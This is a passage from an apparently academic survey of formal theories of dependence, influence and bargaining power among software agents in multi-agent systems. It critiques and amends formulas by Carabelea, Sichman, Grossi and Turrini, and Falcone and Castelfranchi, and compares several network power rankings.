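In formula 8, p is one of X's own powers, such as B's power to negotiate in electronic markets. This power doesn't have to be related to the goal for which X needs Y. Because B needs A for printing, A gains influence over B's negotiating. A narrow ability can therefore give an agent influence over unrelated matters.

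By formula 7, A has power over B if B believes, even falsely, that it depends on A. If E sets an empty box on a desk and convinces B that it is the office's only printer, E has power over B. But if B needs to print a page and mistakes A's printer for a scanner, A has no power over B. Sichman and Demazeau instead treat power, like dependence, as a relation that exists whether or not the agents are aware of it, so they could describe a social power that neither agent ever detects.

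Each view gets part of the office right. E can probably get B to negotiate for it, at least until noon, so B's false belief has given E something real. But E can't affect whether B's report comes out on paper, while the owner of the overlooked printer can. We can keep both facts by defining power over from dependence alone, and leaving belief to the definition of influence:

```
power_over(Y, X, g)  =  depends_on(X, Y, g)                                (7*)
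infl_power(Y, X, p)  =  power_of(X, p) and there is a g such that
                        goal(X, g) and believes(X, depends_on(X, Y, g))    (8*)
```

E now has influence over B but no power over it. A already has power over B, and will also gain influence over B once B finds out what A's machine is for.

In Carabelea and colleagues' informal description, both agents know that B depends on A, but the formulas require only that B believe it. If A hasn't noticed B's difficulty, it still has influencing power under formula 8 but doesn't know it could use that power. Their notion of access to a personal power can apply here too, so that A has access to its influence over B only once it knows of that influence and can decide to use it.

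Both versions of formula 8 still attribute too much influence to A. If B needs A to print one report, A has influencing power over everything that B is able and permitted to do, including selling its house, even though B would rather go without the report. We should add the condition that B would rather use the power for A than give up the goal for which it needs A. B's need for the report may then give A influence over an hour of B's negotiating, but not over the sale of its house.

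### How A gains the use of B's skill

The remaining formulas describe what happens when A uses its influence. The arrow means that if everything on its left holds, so does everything on its right.

```
ind_power(Y, p)  =  there is an X such that power_of(X, p)
                    and transferred_to(X, Y, p)                             (9)

power(X, p) and puts_at_disposal_of(X, Y, p)
    ⇒  ind_power(Y, p)                                                     (10)

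power_of(X, p) and access_to(X, p) and puts_at_disposal_of(X, Y, p)
    ⇒  power_of(X, p) and not access_to(X, p)
       and transferred_to(X, Y, p)                                         (11)

power(X, p) and infl_power(Y, X, p) and requests_power(Y, X, p)
    ⇒  puts_at_disposal_of(X, Y, p)                                        (12)
```

Suppose A asks B to put its power to negotiate at A's disposal. Since A has influencing power over B, B does so (formula 12). B keeps its skill but gives A access to it, so A now decides when B negotiates (formula 11). A therefore has an indirect power to negotiate (formulas 9 and 10). B will negotiate on A's behalf whenever A wants, even though A hasn't learned how.

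The original example ends there, with B's report still unprinted. A has influence over B only because B needs A to print the report, yet in the formulas B puts its skill at A's disposal while A neither prints anything nor promises to. To describe an exchange, the formulas need a second transfer, in which A puts its printing at B's disposal.

B also can't refuse, because under formula 12 a request from an agent with influencing power always succeeds. Carabelea and colleagues acknowledge that an autonomous agent can refuse, but they don't pursue the point and refer readers to Carabelea, Castelfranchi and Boissier (2004), *Autonomie et pouvoir social. Vers une formalisation*, for the link between power and autonomy. This simplification is a significant weakness in a theory that grew out of an objection to assumed benevolence, because it makes B as compliant as the agents the Rome group objected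 to.

It also breaks down when the dependence is reciprocal. If A can't negotiate, wants something negotiated, and knows that it needs B to do it, then B has influencing power over A as well. B could then ask A to print something, and A would have to agree. Each agent could get the other's services by asking, and neither could hold out for better terms.

The repair is to add B's acceptance to the left side of formula 12:

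```
power(X, p) and infl_power(Y, X, p) and requests_power(Y, X, p)
    and accepts(X, Y, p)  ⇒  puts_at_disposal_of(X, Y, p)                 (12*)
```

B has a reason to accept if it expects A to print the report only in return, and wants the report more than it minds negotiating. If B knows A will print for anyone who asks politely, B depends on A just as much but has no reason to accept.

Formulas 11 and 12 also contradict each other as written. Suppose B has full power to negotiate, which by definition includes access to that power. If A asks for it, B puts it at A's disposal (formula 12) and so doesn't have access to it (formula 11), which contradicts the assumption that B has access. Carabelea and colleagues plainly mean that B has access before the transfer and lacks it afterwards, but their formulas have no symbol for time. Attaching a time to each condition, as Falcone and Castelfranchi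 do in their notation, removes the contradiction.

B doesn't necessarily lose access to its negotiating skill by agreeing to negotiate for A. It still has the skill and could negotiate for itself when A has nothing for it to do. The loss is easier to see with a resource. If B lets A take its car at any moment, B can't count on driving it to the airport. For a skill, it is more accurate to say that B loses access only while A is using it, or when B has to stay free in case A calls. An agreement may also be much narrower than "whenever A wants", such as one negotiation in exchange for one printed report.

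A's new indirect power may affect agents who had no part in the deal. Suppose F needs somebody to negotiate a purchase, and A can tell B to do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi count gaining indirect power among the events that change a dependence network, so F should now depend on A. But F doesn't depend on A under formula 5, which counts only what A can do itself, and A still can't negotiate. The repaired version has the same gap, which we can close by letting a helper supply a missing part either directly or through an indirect power. A then has power over F because of B's negotiating skill. F could ask B directly, but if B has promised to negotiate only when A tells it to, B will have to send F back to A.

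## How do agents work out whom they need and which agreements can hold?

F wasted a request because it knew what B could do but not what B had promised A. To avoid such mistakes, an agent needs information about the others and a way to draw conclusions from it. In the 1990s, Jaime Sichman designed a procedure for this, which he calls a social reasoning mechanism. *DEPINT* (Sichman, 1998) runs it in a small artificial society that agents can enter and leave at any time.

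### A procedure for finding a partner

Each agent keeps a private file on every agent it knows of, including itself, that lists the agent's goals, actions, resources and plans. It fills these files with what it perceives, what others tell it and what it infers. Sichman assumes that agents describe themselves correctly but may be wrong about others. He also assumes that they never lie and don't automatically help one another.

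An agent that wants to act uses its files as follows:

1. It picks its most important achievable goal. A goal is achievable if the agent has a plan for it and somebody now in the society can perform each action in that plan.
2. Among the plans that meet this condition, it picks the cheapest.
3. If it can carry out the whole plan alone, it does so. Otherwise it lists the agents that can perform an action it lacks.
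4. It works out whether each of them needs it in return, and sends a proposal to the most promising one.
5. If that agent refuses, it tries the next. When it runs out of partners it tries another plan, and when it runs out of plans it tries another goal.

Sichman gives two rules for choosing the most promising partner. First, an agent should prefer mutual dependence to reciprocal dependence, because a partner with the same goal has no reason to take the help and give nothing back. Second, it should prefer a partner that recognizes its own need, because it then doesn't have to persuade that partner.

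To apply the rule about persuasion, an agent has to consider whose plans it is reasoning from. Suppose B needs A to print a report, and A wants to buy a new printer. B's only plan for buying things is to negotiate in an electronic market, which A can't do, so B concludes from its own plans that the two have a reciprocal dependence. But A plans to order from a catalogue, which it can do alone, so when B reasons from A's plans, it finds that A doesn't need it. Sichman calls a dependence "locally believed" if B finds it only from its own plans, and "mutually believed" if B finds it from both sets of plans.

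The term "mutually believed" is misleading because all the beliefs are B's. B consults its own beliefs about A's plans, but A may have changed those plans or never thought about B.

The two rules, as Sichman summarises them, can also favour different partners. For example, B may have to choose between a partner that shares its goal but plans to reach it differently and one that has a different goal and knows it needs B.

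Even a partner that knows what it needs may not act on that need. In the example of the broken e-mail server, Miceli and Cesta point out that John can use his ancient Greek to get Carol's help only if she believes both that she needs his translation and that restarting the server will get it for her. Restarting the server doesn't in itself produce a translation, so John has to connect the two by promising to translate if she restarts it or threatening not to if she doesn't. A proposal in Sichman's program contains such a promise because it includes what the sender offers, and the recipient has no reason to doubt it because his agents never lie.

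### Researchers looking for co-authors

Sichman tried the procedure on an imaginary laboratory with five researchers. The numbers show how important each goal is to ag5, the agent whose decisions he follows.

| Agent | Goals | Relevant skills | Has plans for its goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ag5 | Write a joint paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation (30); write a paper on multi-agent systems (20); review a programming paper (10) | Writing about multi-agent systems; analysing programming papers | Yes |
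| ag6 | Write a telecommunications paper; review papers on signal processing and software engineering | Writing and analysing telecommunications papers; LaTeX, a typesetting system | Yes |
| ag7 | Write a signal-processing paper; review papers on telecommunications and software engineering | Writing and analysing signal-processing papers; LaTeX | Yes |
| ag8 | Write a paper on multi-agent systems | LaTeX | No |
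| ag9 | Write a joint paper on multi-agent systems and social simulation | None listed | No |

At first ag5 is alone. It can't typeset either of its papers, so it settles for the review, its least important goal.

Then ag6 and ag7 arrive and introduce themselves. Both know LaTeX, so the paper on multi-agent systems becomes achievable, and ag5 asks ag6 to typeset it. But ag5 has no skill that ag6 wants, so ag6 refuses. Agent ag7 also refuses, and ag5 goes back to the review. "Achievable" therefore means only that the agents have the necessary skills between them, not that the others will use theirs for ag5.

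This changes when ag8 arrives. It wants the same paper as ag5 and can typeset it, but it can't write the section on multi-agent systems. From its own plan, ag5 infers a mutual dependence and asks ag8 rather than ag6 or ag7. The dependence is only locally believed: ag5 believes in it, but ag8 has no plan from which to infer it. Under Sichman's rule on persuasion, that counts against ag8, yet ag8 accepts because it has no plan. An agent without a plan may be much easier to persuade than one with a different plan, but the ranking treats them alike.

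Sichman also infers from the files that ag6 and ag7 would trade reviews, since each can analyse a paper the other has to review. Neither can find help with the software-engineering paper, but he still classes them as "dependent" for that goal, meaning here only that they can't reach it alone.

In the last run, ag6, ag7 and ag8 leave and ag9 arrives. The person running the program makes ag5 infer, wrongly, that ag9 can use LaTeX and can write about social simulation. The joint paper now looks achievable, so ag5 proposes it. ag9 replies that it can't write the section, rather than simply refusing. ag5 then deletes that skill from its file on ag9, because it trusts what an agent says about itself more than an inference.

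Sichman reports that ag5 ends up with the review again. But ag5 corrects only the belief that its latest request tested, so it still believes that ag9 can use LaTeX. By the program's rules, it should therefore first make a second hopeless proposal, this time about the paper on multi-agent systems.

These runs show that the procedure can work, but each is a single hand-made case, so they don't show how often it finds a partner or whether another procedure would do better. Sichman argues that his agents need fewer messages than those in the contract net, an older method in which an agent announces a task and collects bids. In DEPINT, newcomers introduce themselves to everyone once, and later proposals go only to likely partners. He doesn't count the messages, though, and the saving would probably disappear in a society where agents come and go often but rarely ask for anything.

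The corrections also rely heavily on agents being honest. If ag9 could write the section but didn't want to, it could deny having the skill, and ag5 would believe it. Sichman acknowledges that if agents could cheat, they would need a different way to revise their beliefs.

### Plans that need more than two agents

DEPINT allows only two partners in a coalition. Morgado and Gaspar (2000) explain in *A Social Reasoning Mechanism Based on a New Approach for Coalition Formation* that an agent whose plan needs three helpers makes a separate deal with each. If the third refuses after the first two have agreed, the agent has no defined way to handle the commitments already made. Sichman suggests storing partial engagements and breaking them if a needed action turns out to be unavailable, but he didn't build this into DEPINT.

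An agent that helps another may need help itself. Suppose B wants a bound report, and A can print it but needs someone else to bind it. Sichman's agents don't reason about a partner's dependence on third parties, so B might overlook a coalition that would work. Searching all such chains in advance isn't practical, because according to Morgado and Gaspar, deciding whether a successful coalition exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

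Their solution is to let A adopt "produce a bound report" as its own goal and find a partner for the binding. B's reasoning stays short because B doesn't need to know that binding is involved, but B can't tell beforehand whether A will find a partner.

A circle of needs causes a different problem. Suppose B needs A to print a report, A needs a ride to the airport from C, and C needs B to negotiate a purchase. No two of them can trade favours. Under Sichman's rules, B finds that it needs A but has nothing A wants, and A refuses. Yet if all three help, each gets what it wants. Grossi and Turrini centre their account on such circles, which they call dependence cycles.

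### Dependence as a favour

Sichman contrasts his approach with game theory, which he groups with theories that treat other agents mainly as limits on what an agent can achieve. Grossi and Turrini think this contrast is a mistake and define dependence using concepts from game theory.

In a game, each player chooses a strategy, and the choices together determine an outcome. A strategy is a best response if the player couldn't do better given what the others are doing. It is dominant if the player couldn't do better whatever the others did. Normally we ask whether a strategy is best for the player who chooses it. Grossi and Turrini ask whether it is best for somebody else:

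```
i depends on j at σ (best response)  =
    for every alternative strategy s of j,
    o(σ) is at least as good for i as o(s, σ₋ⱼ)

i depends on j at σ (dominant strategy)  =
    for every combination τ,
    o(σⱼ, τ₋ⱼ) is at least as good for i as o(τ)
```

Here σ (sigma) is the combination of strategies the players choose, σⱼ is j's strategy, σ₋ⱼ is everyone else's strategies, and o gives the outcome. So B depends on A if A is doing what is best for B.

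This definition describes who is doing whom a favour at a particular outcome, which differs from dependence as a lack of ability. If A refuses to print, B still needs A just as much, but B doesn't depend on A by this definition, because refusing isn't what is best for B.

It also counts A as dependent on B when B's choice makes no difference to A. If A has no use for negotiating, everything B might do is equally good for A, so every option is "best" for A and A counts as depending on B. Requiring B's alternatives to be worse for A would exclude such cases.

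### Changing places in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose A and B are considering trading printing for negotiating, and both dislike the work. Their payoffs are as follows, with A's first.

| | B negotiates | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A prints** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A refuses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game in which each player has a reason to make a choice that leaves both worse off. If B negotiates, A gets 3 by refusing and 2 by printing. If B refuses, A gets 1 by refusing and 0 by printing. Refusing is therefore dominant for A, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both refuse and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each.

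When both agents help, each does what is best for the other, so they depend on each other. When both refuse, each does what is best for itself, so each depends only on itself. When A helps and B refuses, both choices are best for B and neither is best for A.

Suppose instead that A decides whether B negotiates and B decides whether A prints. Each still wants the highest payoff for itself. If A makes B negotiate, A gets 2 if it has to print and 3 if it doesn't. If A lets B refuse, A gets 0 or 1. So A makes B negotiate whatever B decides about the printing. B makes A print for the same reason, and both get 2.

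Exchanging payoffs has the same effect. Each agent keeps control of its own work but receives the payoff that the other would have had:

| | B negotiates | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A prints** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **A refuses** | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |

Printing now gives A 2 or 3, and refusing gives it 0 or 1, so printing is dominant. Grossi and Turrini's definition swaps the players' strategies and keeps their preferences the same, but relabeling the choices in the resulting game gives this same table.

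They call an outcome reciprocal if all the players can be sorted into separate cycles in which each player depends on the next. A player who depends on itself counts as a cycle of one. More generally, they prove that an outcome is reciprocal exactly when some exchange of strategies turns it into an equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing its choice alone.

To see why, suppose each player controls the strategy of the player it depends on. It has no reason to change that strategy, which is already the best one for it. Conversely, if an exchange produces an equilibrium, each player is choosing what is best for itself, and we can find the cycles by following who controls whose strategy. In the circle of three, B would control A's printing, A would control C's driving, and C would control B's negotiating.

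Grossi and Turrini define an agreement as a reciprocal outcome together with an exchange that makes it an equilibrium. If equilibrium means that each player plays a dominant strategy, the Prisoner's Dilemma has two agreements. A and B can change places and both help, or keep their places and both refuse.

### Agreements that no group would leave

Grossi and Turrini choose between agreements by asking whether any group of players (a single player counts as a group) would rather make a different one. A group upsets an agreement if its members can make another among themselves that leaves them all better off, whatever agreements the remaining players then make.

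A and B would both abandon an agreement to refuse, because each gets 1 from it and 2 from helping each other. The agreement to help holds because they can't both do better, and A wouldn't gain by withdrawing. If A refused to print, B's only remaining agreement would be to refuse as well, and A would drop from 2 to 1.

This resembles the core, a standard idea in cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group can guarantee something better for all its members. But in *Strategic Reasoning in Interdependence*, Turrini (2011) objects that the classical account ignores what the members can do for one another. Grossi and Turrini therefore define "dependence games", in which groups can act only through agreements. They prove, in their second theorem, that no group can upset an agreement exactly when its outcome is in the core of the dependence game.

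Taken literally, the definitions don't quite support this theorem. Suppose again that A has no use for negotiating, and that both agents dislike working. A trivially depends on B, so there is an agreement in which A prints for nothing. A would upset this agreement by refusing to print. But the formal definition allows a group's exchange to involve players outside the group. B alone can therefore claim control of A's printing, and A prints in every agreement that includes this claim. By the definition, B can "force" A to print, so the outcome in which both refuse is outside the core, even though no group can upset the agreement to refuse. The theorem holds if groups may exchange strategies only among their own members, as the proof assumes.

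Requiring dominant strategies also rules out some obvious agreements. Suppose A and B want to meet, and each can go to the café or the library. Neither has a choice that is best whatever the other does, so no dominant-strategy agreement exists. Grossi and Turrini show that every outcome of such a game is in the core, even those where A and B miss each other, because no group can act without an agreement. The best-response version allows them to agree on the café, since going there is best for each if the other does too.

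Their example of three jurors also casts doubt on Sichman's rule of preferring mutual dependence. All three want to convict the defendant, but each would rather leave the guilty votes to the other two. If all vote guilty, each gets 3. A juror who switches gets 4 while the others fall to 2, so each is tempted to switch despite the shared goal. The rule can fail like this when a group can reach its goal without one member's contribution. It works for ag5 and ag8 because neither gets a paper unless both contribute, assuming that each thinks the paper is worth the effort.

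### Who carries out the exchange?

Grossi and Turrini illustrate the exchange of strategies with a puzzle from Rohit Parikh. A stranger offers two riders a race, with $100 going to the owner of the slower horse. Each rider holds back, so the race never finishes. Another stranger tells them to swap horses. Now each wants to ride fast so that the horse he is on beats his own.

Once the riders have swapped horses, neither has to keep a promise. But B can't take over A's skill at printing the way it could a horse. A and B can only promise to behave as if they had changed places, and in the original table, A still gets 3 rather than 2 if it breaks its promise while B keeps its own. The theorems don't rule this out because they only compare agreements with one another, and the outcome in which A cheats isn't an agreement.

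Grossi and Turrini's *Dependence in Games and Dependence Games* also considers partial agreements, which cover only some of the players. A group can upset a partial agreement only if its members do better whatever the outsiders do, including actions that no agreement covers. An agreement to help each other still holds by this test, since if A refuses, it can be sure of only 1, because B might refuse too. But if B has already finished negotiating, A can be sure of 3.

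A deposit could replace the exchange. Suppose the payoffs are amounts of money, and an outsider takes a deposit from each agent and keeps it if the agent refuses to help. If the deposit is larger than 1, refusing brings A less than 2 when B helps and less than 0 when B doesn't, so A does better by printing in both cases. Neither agent has to give up control of its own actions, but both now depend on the outsider to hold the money and judge whether A printed the report properly.

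Memory can help agents that will meet again. Miceli and Cesta give their planning agent a record of past interactions so that it can tell who owes it a favour under a norm of reciprocation. The agent could also use this record to avoid agents that have let it down, although the record is little help in a single deal with a stranger.

All these results also assume that the payoffs are right. Agents in an office may not know one another's preferences, as the jurors in Grossi and Turrini's example do. Between two agents, a mistake about preferences may lead only to a refused offer, but in a circle it can do more damage. Suppose A prints B's report, expecting C to drive A to the airport, but C no longer wants anything negotiated. C then has no reason to drive, and A has worked for nothing even though it was right about what B wanted.

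DEPINT's agents might not learn much from such a failure. When ag9 lacked a skill, it told ag5 which belief to correct. But ag6, which wanted nothing that ag5 could offer, refused without giving a reason. An agent refused this way can't tell whether it has misjudged the other's goals or offered too little.

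## How much bargaining power does dependence give, and how can an agent change it?

To avoid offering too little, an agent needs to know how strong its bargaining position is. Knowing only whether B depends on A isn't enough, since B depends on A whether or not C also has a printer. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore turn dependence into a number, which they call the "objective potential for negotiation".

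### Partners, abilities and rivals

Suppose A wants a purchase negotiated. In lightly simplified notation, A's negotiating potential for that task is:

```
potential(A, s)  =  the sum, over every agent L with the power to do s, of

      depends_on(L, A, k) × ability(L, s) × ability(A, k)
      ---------------------------------------------------              (13)
                        1 + rivals(L)
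```

Here s is the task A wants done, and k is a task L wants done. The dependence term is 1 if L needs A for k and 0 if it doesn't, so a skilled negotiator who needs nothing from A adds nothing to A's potential. The ability terms are the degrees of ability introduced earlier. The rivals are other agents who want L's help with something else at the same time and can offer help in return.

Suppose A's ability to print is 0.9 and B's ability to negotiate is 0.8, both above the 0.75 threshold for having a power. If nobody else wants B's help, A's potential is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If B's ability rises to 0.9 but two other agents compete with A for B's help, A's potential is divided by three and falls to 0.81 ÷ 3 = 0.27.

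With only A and B in the office, B's potential for getting its report printed is also 0.72, because it is calculated from the same two abilities. So for an isolated pair, the number measures how promising a deal is, not who will get the better terms. Now suppose C joins them, prints as well as A and also needs a negotiator. A and C compete for B, and each has a potential of 0.36. B can deal with either, so its potential rises to 0.72 + 0.72 = 1.44.

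The formula overstates A's potential if C wants nothing from B but prints for anyone who asks. C isn't a rival for B's help, so A's potential stays at 0.72, even though B has no reason to negotiate with A. The formula can also understate A's potential. If D wants B's help and offers an official stamp in return, D counts as a rival, although a stamp is no substitute for a printed page and D's offer does A no harm if B has time to help both. The division confuses how busy B is with how easily B could replace A.

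The measure also leaves out A's own alternatives. If A learns to negotiate, it joins the list of agents able to do the task but adds zero to the sum, because it can't depend on itself. Its potential stays at 0.72, even though it can now do the task without B.

Economists treat the ability to walk away as central to bargaining power. *A theory on power in networks* (Bozzo and Franceschet, 2018) explains this with John Nash's bargaining solution. Two agents divide one unit of money, and each has a backup amount it can collect if they fail to agree. Under Nash's solution, each gets its backup plus half of what is left over. With no backups, A and B get 0.5 each. If A has a backup of 0.4 and B has none, 0.6 is left over, so A gets 0.7 and B gets 0.3.

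Formula 13 also leaves out how much each agent wants its goal. Falcone and Castelfranchi defer this to a later theory of the "degree of dependence", which would include the value of the goal and the number of reliable alternatives. The sociologist Richard Emerson had based dependence on the same two factors in 1962.

### When beliefs replace facts

A can't use its potential of 0.72 if B thinks A's printer is a scanner. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore define a "real" potential, which counts B as a partner only if A and B both believe that B can negotiate and that B depends on A. A's real potential is zero while B mistakes the printer for a scanner. It rises to 0.72 once B discovers what the machine does and A notices B's need.

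However, beliefs only decide which partners count. The calculation still uses the actual dependence, abilities and rivals. For example, B thinks E's empty box contains a printer. E knows that B doesn't depend on the box, so B fails the fourth condition. Even if E also thought there was a printer inside, B's actual dependence would be zero, so E's real potential would be zero too. E would still have influence over B in either case.

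The real potential measures the exchanges that both agents can see and could carry out. It doesn't measure what an agent can get by deception, which is odd because the paper later describes how agents profit by manipulating beliefs.

### What trust adds

B may know that it needs A and still not deal with A, because it doubts that A will print the report after B has done its part. According to Falcone and Castelfranchi, if B believes that it depends on A, it already has some trust in A, because it believes that A is able to help. But B must also believe that A will do it. Falcone and Castelfranchi measure this second belief with a "degree of willingness" between 0 and 1, and define the degree of trust as believed ability times believed willingness. If B thinks A's ability to print is 0.9 but its willingness is only 0.5, B's trust in A is 0.45.

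The exchange itself can make an agent willing to do its part. In one case, B is motivated to negotiate if it believes that it depends on A and that A is motivated to print. A's motivation has the same form, so it requires A to believe that B is motivated. Each agent has a reason to deliver if it expects the other to deliver, but not if it expects to be let down. Mutual trust and mutual distrust are therefore both self-consistent, and of two pairs of agents with identical needs and skills, one may exchange regularly and the other not at all.

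An agent's "trust capital" for a task is the sum of everyone's trust in it for that task. If B's trust in A's printing is 0.45 and F's is 0.81, A's trust capital among the two is 1.26. Falcone and Castelfranchi criticise organisation theorists for looking mainly at who is connected to whom, when connections become valuable only if people also trust each other. But trust capital also counts agents that trust A's printing and never have anything to print. They could recommend A to others, but A can't use its printing to bargain with them.

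Falcone and Castelfranchi don't put trust back into their formula for negotiating potential. We can do so, and at the same time let the deceiver's influence show up:

```
potential(A, s)  =  the sum, over every agent L that believes
                    it depends on A for some task k, of

           trust(L, A, k) × trust(A, L, s)
      ------------------------------------------                      (13*)
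      1 + alternatives to A that L believes it has
```

The first trust term is L's trust in A to do k, and the second is A's trust in L to do s. Suppose B's trust in E's supposed printer is 0.81, E's trust in B's negotiating is 0.72, and B knows of no other printer. E's potential is then about 0.58, until B opens the box and sees whether it contains a printer. The division is a rough choice, since one alternative needn't exactly halve an agent's influence, but the number now depends on what B considers when deciding whether to accept.

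### Other ways to rank agents

Formula 13 concerns one agent and one task. Other researchers start from the whole network of dependences and rank everyone in it. In *From social power to social importance* (2007), Boella, Sauro and van der Torre measure how discontented the other agents would be if a given agent left the society. They adapt the β-measure (beta-measure), which René van den Brink and Robert Gilles had devised for domination in networks. It gives each agent one point to divide equally among those it depends on, and an agent's score is the total that it receives:

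```
β(a)  =  the sum, over every agent c that depends on a, of
         1 ÷ (number of agents on whom c depends)                      (14)
```

*The β-ranking and the β-measure for directed networks* (Bouyssou and Marchant, 2018) later gave sets of conditions that characterise the β-measure and the ranking it produces.

If B can get its report from either A or C, the β-measure gives each of them half a point, which seems about right. If B needs both a page from A and a stamp from D, each again gets half a point, but now B would lose the whole report if either left. A measure of discontent should distinguish these cases, so the plain β-measure isn't enough. The equal split makes more sense as a measure of bargaining power, even when B needs both A and D, because B has to compensate them both with time from the same afternoon.

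In *Evaluating Power of Agents from Dependence Relations in Boolean Games*, Jonathan Ben-Naim and Emiliano Lorini list conditions that a ranking of agents by power should satisfy and examine which methods meet them. Under one group of conditions, "transitivity", an agent has more power if it has more dependents or more powerful ones. Under a second group, "dilution", a dependent adds less to an agent's power if it also depends on others. Under a third, "redundancy", an agent has less power if its dependents overlap, for example because one depends on another.

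Each idea is reasonable, but no ranking of agents by power can fully satisfy all of them. Suppose B depends on both A and C, G depends only on H, and nobody depends on B or G. A and H then have one dependent each, and the two dependents are equally powerful. By transitivity, A ranks at least as high as H, but by dilution, H ranks strictly above A. Ben-Naim and Lorini find six such conflicts between pairs of conditions, so anyone ranking agents by power has to choose which idea to give up.

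The new method, designed to satisfy transitivity, starts every agent with one point. In each round, an agent's score becomes one plus the sum of its dependents' scores from the previous round. Two agents are ranked by the first round in which their scores differ, and the one with the higher score in that round ranks higher. An agent therefore benefits from having powerful dependents.

Bozzo and Franceschet argue for nearly the reverse. In their measure, an agent is powerful if its neighbours in the network are weak:

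```
x(i)  =  the sum, over every neighbour j of i, of  1 ÷ x(j)            (15)
```

Here x(i) is agent i's power, and the equation can give stronger ties more weight. It is meant for networks in which one exchange rules out another, as when people must divide limited time among those who want to talk to them. An agent whose neighbours have nobody else to talk to gets nearly all of their attention.

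The equation often has no solution. In a row of three agents, if the middle one has power x, the two at the ends each have power 1/x. The middle agent's power is then x + x, so x would have to equal 2x. Bozzo and Franceschet solve this by giving every agent a small tie to itself, which also lets them represent power that doesn't come from the network, such as charisma.

### One row of agents, several rankings

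Bozzo and Franceschet use a row of five agents to distinguish power from centrality, and the same row shows where the other measures disagree. Each agent can deal only with its immediate neighbours, any of whom could do the job it needs done. All abilities are set to 1.

| Measure | Agents 1 and 5 | Agents 2 and 4 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dependents | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Negotiating potential (13) and β-measure (14) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
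| Ben-Naim and Lorini's accounts after two rounds | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Power equation (15), with self-ties of 0.15 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 0.87 |
| Nash bargaining, one deal per agent | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Number of agents who can't do without it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Formulas 13 and 14 give the same result because, in this row, everyone else who depends on a neighbour is also a rival for its help. Dividing by one plus the number of rivals is therefore the same as splitting the neighbour's point among all who depend on it.

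Some accounts rank agent 3 first because its two neighbours are the best connected. In the power equation, those neighbours are a disadvantage, because agent 2 can tell agent 3 that it would rather deal with agent 1, who has nobody else, and agent 4 can say the same about agent 5. When Nash bargaining is extended to networks, agent 3 gets no more than the agents at the ends.

The disagreement depends on why a dependent is powerful. In Ben-Naim and Lorini's example, Mary needs Bill because he is the only mechanic in town, and Bill needs Alice because she is the only baker. Mary doesn't thereby depend on Alice, who can't repair a car. But Alice may be able to get Bill to repair Mary's car, or to refuse, so Bill's power over Mary is useful to Alice. Bill is powerful because customers need him, but he has no alternative to Alice. Agent 2 is powerful partly because it does have an alternative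 to agent 3. "Powerful" can therefore describe a dependent that adds to an agent's power because others need it, or one that reduces the agent's power because it can go elsewhere.

The last row of the table uses the veto-based notion of dependence that Ben-Naim and Lorini prefer, which counts only indispensable helpers. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each have two possible helpers, so they depend on nobody. Only agents 1 and 5 are dependent, and agents 2 and 4 rank highest. If we use these dependences in the accounts method, agent 3 drops from first place to a tie for last. In this row, the choice of which dependences to count affects the ranking more than the method of adding them up.

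Bozzo and Franceschet also apply their equation to Europe's natural gas pipelines, treating two countries as neighbours if a pipeline crosses their border. Germany is both central and powerful. Norway is second in centrality but not among the ten most powerful countries. Italy is third in power but not among the ten most central, and its neighbours in the network (Austria, Switzerland, Croatia, Slovenia, Tunisia and Libya) have few other connections.

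This is limited evidence about bargaining. Bozzo and Franceschet ignore the direction of gas flow, so a country that produces gas and one that only burns it can look alike. They also compare their ranking with other rankings rather than with the prices that countries pay. Germany is second by the power equation but fourteenth by Nash bargaining, where it ties with twelve other countries. Only data on actual deals could show which ranking is more accurate.

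### Making others more dependent

Falcone and Castelfranchi describe several ways an agent can change its place in the network by increasing others' dependence on it or their trust in it. Most of these have an honest and a dishonest version, or at least one version that changes the situation and another that changes only what others believe about the situation.

| Move | Changing the facts | Changing only beliefs |
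|---|---|---|
| Weakening the partner | A takes away the manual from which B was learning to print | A tells B that printing is too hard to learn |
| Inducing a new want | A gets B to want its reports bound, and A has the only binding machine | A gets B to want binding, and falsely claims to have a machine |
| Discrediting rivals | A buys up the paper that C needs | A tells B that C's printer smudges |
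| Improving itself | A buys a more reliable printer | A exaggerates how reliable its printer is |
| Advertising | None: A's skill stays the same | A puts up a sign, or shows B a certificate |

Inducing a want is a special case, because B then really has the want. In the right-hand column, only B's belief about who can satisfy it is false.

In Falcone and Castelfranchi's formulas, the effect on the partner's beliefs is what matters, and they explicitly add that these beliefs may be false when the aim is to weaken a partner or induce a want. A therefore gains little at first from changing the facts if B's beliefs stay the same. If A removes the manual and B never looks for it, B still thinks it can print whenever it likes. A can also change B's beliefs while leaving the facts alone, which works at once but can fail later, when B tries C's printer and finds that the pages come out clean.

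A may also lose more than it gained if B discovers the trick. To make B dependent by weakening it, A needs B to believe that A is able and willing to help. If B learns that its colleague A hid its manual, B has reason to doubt that A is willing, and in formula 13* this loss of trust can outweigh any gain from B's lack of alternatives.

If nobody finds out, though, an agent that already has a power can raise its potential more by getting rid of its only rival than by improving itself. In the office with C, A's potential by formula 13 is 0.36. It would rise to 0.40 if A's printer became perfect, and to 0.72 if C left. More generally, with a threshold of 0.75, further practice can never raise such an agent's potential by more than a third, while losing its only rival always doubles it. Self-improvement helps an agent still below the threshold much more, because the agent goes from having nothing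 to offer to having something.

Advertising helps when an agent A is better than others think. A may have to move to where another agent B can see it, and show something that B will accept as proof. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat the cost of acquiring such a signal as evidence of its credibility. But cost alone isn't enough, because B would learn nothing from a certificate that the owner of a terrible printer could buy at the same price. The certificate has to be harder to get for those who don't deserve it, so one from an examiner who turns people away is better evidence than one from an examiner who only charges a fee.

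Falcone and Castelfranchi expect signals from a highly trusted third party to be more expensive and more effective. When A uses the examiner to gain power over B, A comes to depend on the examiner for its standing with B, which gives the examiner some power over A.

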